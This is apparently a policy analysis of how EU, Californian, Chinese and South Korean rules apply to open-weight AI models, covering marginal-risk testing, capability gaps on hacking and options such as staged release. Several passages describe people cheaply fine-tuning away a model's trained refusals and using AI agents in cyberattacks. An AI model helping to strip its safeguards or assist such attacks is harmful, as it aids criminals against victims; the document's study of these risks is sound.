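California's SB 53 applies to both open and closed models. A large developer that published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still need to have a safety framework, produce a transparency report and report incidents. Open release mainly changes the security duty. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must explain how the developer secures "unreleased model weights", so the duty doesn't cover weights it has published.

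New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, so publishing the weights doesn't take a developer outside that law either.

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a company releases an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a student fine-tunes it with another 10^19. On a literal reading, the student has trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report before sharing it. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and exempting modifications below a minimum amount of compute would prevent it.

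South Korea's test doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, but it applies to AI systems rather than models, so a developer that published only the weights could argue that it had not supplied a system. The ministry would then have to decide whether the safety duties fell on the developer, the companies that built systems from the weights, or both.

### Duties that assume control

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk continue after release, but publishing the weights changes what a developer can do to meet them.

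| Duty | If the developer alone runs the model | Once copies circulate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Examine logs and suspend users | Search public sources and invite reports |
| Correction | Replace the model for everyone | Publish a new version and ask hosts to adopt it |
| Incident reports | Use its own records of what happened | Rely on what victims, hosts and journalists provide |
| Withdrawal and recall | Switch the model off | Stop official downloads and ask others to delete copies |
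| Securing the weights | Continues | Ends |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) suggests several ways to monitor a model without seeing users' conversations. A developer can look for signs of misuse in software repositories, known malware and public forums, pay people who find faults, and support outside research. These methods should find a popular tool for making sexual images or a criminal group that advertises its malware, but they won't find someone who asks a private copy for help with a pathogen.

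Incident reporting has the same difficulty. The deadlines begin only when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be months after the event if the first sign is a newspaper article. Reports under the Code should also include the inputs that led to the harm, which may be known only to the person running the copy. The developer can comply by stating what it doesn't know, but its reports will often lack detail. It must also tell downstream developers and users how to report incidents, which is an easy way to learn of problems sooner.

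Correction works fairly well for ordinary faults. If a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, the developer can publish a corrected version and warn the companies known to host the old one. Most of them will want to switch to avoid harming their customers. But an attacker who prefers the old version can keep it.

EU product law distinguishes between withdrawing a product, which stops further supply, and recalling it from the people who already have it. A developer can withdraw an open-weight model from its own download page and ask Hugging Face to remove other copies, but it can't recall the model from private computers. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have covered only copies the developer controlled.

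Licences give developers little control over weights they have released. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Chae and colleagues point out that developers usually can't detect a breach, and that American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that users never clearly accepted. Weights may not qualify for copyright, because a computer produced them and copyright requires a human author. If they don't, many open licences would have little legal force against someone who ignored them.

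Developers of open-weight models have to rely mainly on the assessment before release. The Code requires safeguards that suit the way the developer plans to distribute the model and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. A developer planning an open release should assume that somebody will remove the model's trained refusals, and should publish the weights only if the risk would still be acceptable without them.

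The developer can also release the model in stages. It might offer the model through an API for six months, watch how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. This delays the benefits of open release, but the developer gets evidence from real use while it can still switch the model off.

### Who answers for a modified copy

In the EU, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most modified copies have no new provider.

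The guidelines imply that the original developer should anticipate many of these smaller changes. They set the threshold at one-third partly because the developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it would affect systemic risk. But the developer should be able to foresee a fine-tune that takes little compute and removes the model's refusals, since people routinely do this to open models. The developer won't be responsible for everything others do with the altered copy, but it could be at fault if it leaves this possibility out of its risk assessment.

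A firm that builds a modified copy into a product also has any duties that apply to that product. If it sells a recruitment tool, for example, it will have to meet the EU's rules for high-risk systems when they apply, whoever counts as the model's provider.

Responsibility can also shift when a developer tries to keep its model out of the EU. Tencent has released Hunyuan models under licences that don't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another firm builds the model into a product for sale there, that firm becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document training that it didn't carry out and may know little about.

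### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a Canadian company called Maple trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Maple has annual revenue of $800 million and publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 in December 2026. A Dutch firm, Polder, fine-tunes the model on 5 billion tokens of customer service records and runs the result as a public chatbot. The fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^21 operations. The last column of the table shows what would happen if Polder used 1.3 × 10^25 operations instead.

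| | Maple publishes the weights | Polder's small fine-tune | Polder's large modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Maple has all the duties for a model with systemic risk | Polder has duties for its chatbot but is not a model provider | Polder becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties |
| China | No filing for the weights alone | Full filing if Polder offers the chatbot there | Full filing if Polder offers the chatbot there |
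| California, SB 53 | No duties | No duties | No duties |

In the EU, Maple must notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model's training compute will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, and appoint a representative before release. If it follows the Code, it must finish its safety framework at least two weeks before it uploads the weights. It has good grounds to contest the classification because the leading models now use about 28 times as much compute. If the Commission agrees, Maple will qualify for the open-source exemption through its Apache licence.

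Polder's fine-tune uses only one two-thousandth of the compute that would normally make Polder a provider, but Polder still has to tell users that they are talking to a machine. If it made the large modification, it would have to notify the Commission itself and assess the new model's systemic risks. Its documentation would cover only its own changes, but it would have to test the whole model to assess the risks properly.

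In China, Maple can release the weights for download without filing, but it would need a full filing to open its own public chatbot. Polder would also need a full filing, because it has changed the weights and runs the model itself. It would probably have to work through a Chinese company and ask Maple for evidence about the original training data. If Maple had already filed a service in China, Polder could avoid most of this by calling that service and adding its own prompts.

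In California, neither company has duties under SB 53, despite Maple's revenue, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even Polder's large modification would bring the total to only 4.9 × 10^25. To reach 10^26, a modifier would have to add 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice what Maple used to train the original model.

AB 2013, California's law on training data, is more likely to matter. According to CalMatters, it also covers substantial modifications, so Polder would probably have to describe its training data if Californians could use the chatbot. Maple's position is less clear because the law refers to a system or service, and Maple has published only a model.

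Suppose an anonymous user removes the model's refusals for a few hundred dollars and uploads the new version. California and China have no model-level rule that applies to the upload. The EU could treat the user as a provider, but only if the change significantly increased systemic risk, the user was acting commercially, and officials could identify them. Maple can ask the platform to delete the altered copy. If Maple follows the Code, it must also reconsider its own assessment if the copy shows that its reasoning was wrong. If the risk is no longer acceptable, Maple has to restrict or withdraw the model, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

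## What stricter duties on open release would gain and cost

Keeping a model's weights private prevents a harm only if people could not have caused it another way. Someone who can't download a new model may turn to a closed one, an older open one or ordinary software. The case for a stricter rule therefore depends on how much open weights add to what people could do with those alternatives, and on what researchers and businesses would lose.

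### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added danger marginal risk. They set out six steps for judging it:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk already exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and older tools.
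5. Consider how easily new defences could offset the addition.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. One study, for instance, showed that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but such information was already on the internet. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show how much of that danger comes from open release.

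The co-authors include staff of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all have an interest in open models. But their test can also count against open release. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share it with non-experts. Many such models run on a phone or laptop, while the developer of a closed model could block the requests. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this, and they expected defenders to keep better access to the tools.

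Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. Its results also depend heavily on the baseline. If officials compare each new open model only with the best existing one, every release may seem to add little risk, even if ten releases together add a lot. Also comparing each new model with the open models of a year earlier would reduce this problem.

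### How far open models trail closed ones

As long as open models trail closed ones, defenders have time to prepare for abilities that anyone will soon be able to download. The UK's AI Security Institute published the most detailed measurements of this gap in hacking ability in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

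The institute also ran models against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack took 32 steps, which the institute estimated a human expert would need 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. The network had no active defenders, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting success against a well-run company.

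Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar estimate for hacking from October. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a smaller gap in general ability, which had widened slightly since October 2025. A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight with private questions.

| Abilities tested | Date of estimate | Open models' delay |
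|---|---|---|
| Hacking, AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking, AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General ability, Epoch index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Various, public benchmarks | Undated | 4–6 months |
| Various, private benchmarks | Undated | 8–10 months |

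The longer delay on private benchmarks is probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune their models for public tests and the questions may leak into training data. The gap also depends heavily on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the best American models in a ranking for front-end coding. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. A rule meant to limit hacking ability would therefore have to measure that ability directly instead of relying on general performance.

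In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models kept trailing by six or seven months, one would match them in October or November. AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open models would repeat the jump.

### Applying the test to cyberattacks

The threat comes from criminals and state-sponsored groups using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that developers built for security testing. It lets AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen this rise in attacks since September. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

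Attackers misuse closed models too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders used AI at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to doing the damage. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to study, so the number is a poor measure of how common misuse is.

Open release removes the developer's ability to monitor and ban users, which is the main existing defence specific to AI. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into open weights, and some open models have hardly any to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive tasks in the British and American tests. But people can also get around bans on closed models, and the NCSC blames the rise on the new frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open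 models or illegal API resellers".

The evidence that open models add to the risk is more about their price than about new abilities. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes an evaluation in which the open model Kimi 2.5 competed well with leading closed models on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. But open models can be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run against the institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, so the extra attempts would help mainly against weaker targets. This is consistent with the NCSC's description of attacks that are faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but exploit familiar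 weaknesses.

Defending against these attacks is possible but takes a lot of work. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and the attacks are noisy enough to detect easily for now. Defenders can use AI too, and Martin reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

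The largest uncertainty is how many of these attacks use open models. The NCSC's published findings don't separate those attacks from ones that use resold access to closed models. Developers' own counts can't settle the question either, because skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out.

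On this evidence, the marginal risk for cyberattacks is higher than it was in early 2024. It still seems moderate, because open models mostly make known attacks cheaper and harder to cut off. How much harm a stricter rule would prevent depends on three numbers:

harm prevented = harm from AI-assisted attacks × share using open models × share of those attackers who would not switch

Suppose the attacks cost $1 billion a month and attackers using open models cause half of that damage. If 80% of those attackers switched to other tools and did as much damage, the rule would prevent $100 million of harm a month. If only 20% switched, it would prevent $400 million. Nobody has measured the switching rate well. It would probably be high at first, since attackers could keep using models they had already downloaded, and would fall as those models became outdated.

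### What users would lose

Open models let hospitals and banks keep confidential records on their own computers and adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can change or retire it without warning. Scientists need the weights for some kinds of safety research, including part of the AI Security Institute's own work. Kapoor and colleagues add that safety filters can make some research impossible, such as simulating toxic behaviour online. For other questions, such as how training data produces bias, researchers need the data as well as the weights.

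The economic evidence is much thinner. Özcan and colleagues cite a count of almost 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, nearly double the year before. They also cite an estimate that open-source software as a whole adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Neither figure measures the value of open-weight AI, because a project on GitHub may have no users and most open-source software has nothing to do with large models.

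The loss also depends on which models the rule covers. Hugging Face hosted just over 3 million public model repositories in September 2026, according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, and very few of those models are near the frontier. A limit on the most dangerous abilities would leave almost all of them unaffected. A bank that needed private hosting could still use a somewhat older model. Its loss would be modest if the newer model were released openly six months later, and larger if it never was.

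### Compliance costs by size of developer

Developers rarely publish what they spend on compliance, so the compliance costs in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the burden varies with size. The training costs are based on the earlier figure of about $14 million for 10^25 operations. The compliance cost in the first row covers a few weeks' work on a copyright policy and a training summary, and the one in the second row covers about ten specialists for a year.

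| Developer of an open model | Training cost | Assumed EU compliance cost | Compliance as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, just above 10^23 operations | $140,000 | $20,000 | 14% |
| Start-up, just above 10^25 | $14 million | $3 million | 21% |
| Large company, 10^27 | $1.4 billion | $10 million | 0.7% |

The burden is heaviest for a start-up just above the systemic-risk threshold, because much of the work is the same for any company with those duties. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the same $3 million would be only about 2% of the training cost. A compulsory delay might hurt the start-up more than the paperwork would, because a rival could release a better open model during a six-month wait and take most of the start-up's users.

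### Models withheld from a market

Some developers have kept models out of places with stricter rules, but the known cases are poor evidence of how model-level duties affect release. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, and Meta's main dispute was with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' posts.

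Tencent's Hunyuan licences exclude the EU, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The UK has no model-level rules, so the AI Act can't fully explain these exclusions. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 cited the Act when they retired those models, but they also wanted to simplify their range.

Withholding an open model harms law-abiding firms most. A European company that respects the licence loses access to the model, while a criminal can download a copy elsewhere.

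### Who should bear the burden of proof

Many open-source developers suspect that the companies calling for limits want to hold back competitors. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argues that the heads of American laboratories would hardly lobby against open models unless they saw them as a serious threat to business. He may be right about their motives, but that doesn't show whether the models are dangerous. The Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* makes the better argument that researchers had not gathered enough evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models.

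Safety researchers who favour limits worry about waiting for that evidence. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examined other ways to achieve the aims of open release. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release the most capable models openly only if there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove safety, since nobody can recall a model once the harm becomes clear. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

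The two sides disagree mainly about who has to prove what. Requiring evidence of safety before release could let a cautious official block almost any model, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless. But if limits require evidence of added harm, that evidence may arrive only after people have copied the weights. For ordinary fraud or crude cyberattacks, the critics of limits have the better case, because society can adapt and the damage is usually recoverable. When the risk is that a model could help someone with a pandemic pathogen, developers should have to show that the added risk is small before they publish the weights.

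Governments also have strategic reasons to promote open models, which they can run on their own computers without a foreign company's permission. The 64 signatories to a declaration from the February 2025 Paris AI summit endorsed open-source AI for the public. The United States did not sign it, but by that summer a senior White House adviser wanted the country to lead in open-weight models. If the US government delayed the release of American models while China did not delay its own, developers elsewhere would probably build on Chinese models.

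The leading open models for hacking in the 2026 tests were Chinese, which is a serious problem for any national rule on open release. Ansari cites an argument that restricting open weights without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. A country acting alone could still prevent some harm if its own developers were about to release a model much more dangerous than any existing open one. It would gain very little by delaying a model that only matched one people could already download.

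### Options between free release and a ban

| Option | What it could prevent | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Misuse that appears while the developer still runs the model | Misuse after publication | Delay for users who need their own copy |
| Testing before release | Publication of a model with a known dangerous ability, if someone acts on the result | Abilities the tests overlook | Experts' time and a short delay |
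| Filtering training data | Expert help on subjects the model never learned | General skills, and facts users supply themselves | Weaker models for legitimate research on those subjects |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Easy access to harmful versions | Private copies | Checks on millions of uploads, and some loss of privacy |

Kimi K3 is an example of staged release with testing. Moonshot opened access to the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. In between, the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability. They had about seven working days, compared with the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most risks, and they described their assessment as preliminary. A month between the two dates would allow proper tests and still be a small sacrifice for most users.

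A longer wait before release would give defenders more time. If every leading open developer held back its weights for an extra six months, the delay before hacking ability reaches attackers would grow from 4–7 months to about 10–13. But attackers need only one good model, so a single developer that refused to wait could cancel most of the gain. Long waits therefore depend on international cooperation, above all with China, though one country can usefully require tests on its own.

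The computing cost of tests is small. Ten runs of GLM-5.2 against the simulated network would cost about $460. Most of the expense is paying experts to design the tests and interpret the results. A public institute could spread that cost by testing small developers' models free of charge, which would address much of the complaint that safety rules favour large companies.

Filtering the training data looks most useful against specialised dangers. If a developer left out detailed work on making pathogens more transmissible, users would have to find and add that knowledge themselves. Vaccine researchers would also get a less helpful model, so the developer might offer them a fuller version under supervision. Filtering is much less promising for hacking, because finding a flaw in order to repair it takes nearly the same knowledge as finding one to exploit.

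Duties could cover platforms that distribute weights and platforms that rent out computers to run them. Kapoor and colleagues think it is feasible to restrict models tailored to make sexual images of real people, but not to stop the spread of the general image models behind them. Volunteers can't do this policing alone. When Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for discussions alleging breaches of the AI Act, they found only 15, ten of them started by one user. They propose automatic checks that tell uploaders what documentation is missing. These would cost little to run but wouldn't detect dangerous abilities.

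Companies that rent out computers have more influence over the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, more than six H100 chips can hold. Most people who want to run one will therefore rent the hardware. Ansari found that 15 of 20 possible controls on running models were already supported by commercial technology. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, but a hosting company's controls can survive it. Those controls won't affect someone using a private server or running a small model on a laptop, and they would be inadequate against a hostile state.

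If hosts had to read every customer's prompts, users would lose much of the privacy that makes open models attractive. A more proportionate duty would require hosts to verify customers who rent enough computing power to run the largest models, and to act quickly on credible reports of attacks. A separate duty could require distribution sites to remove versions built for abuse.
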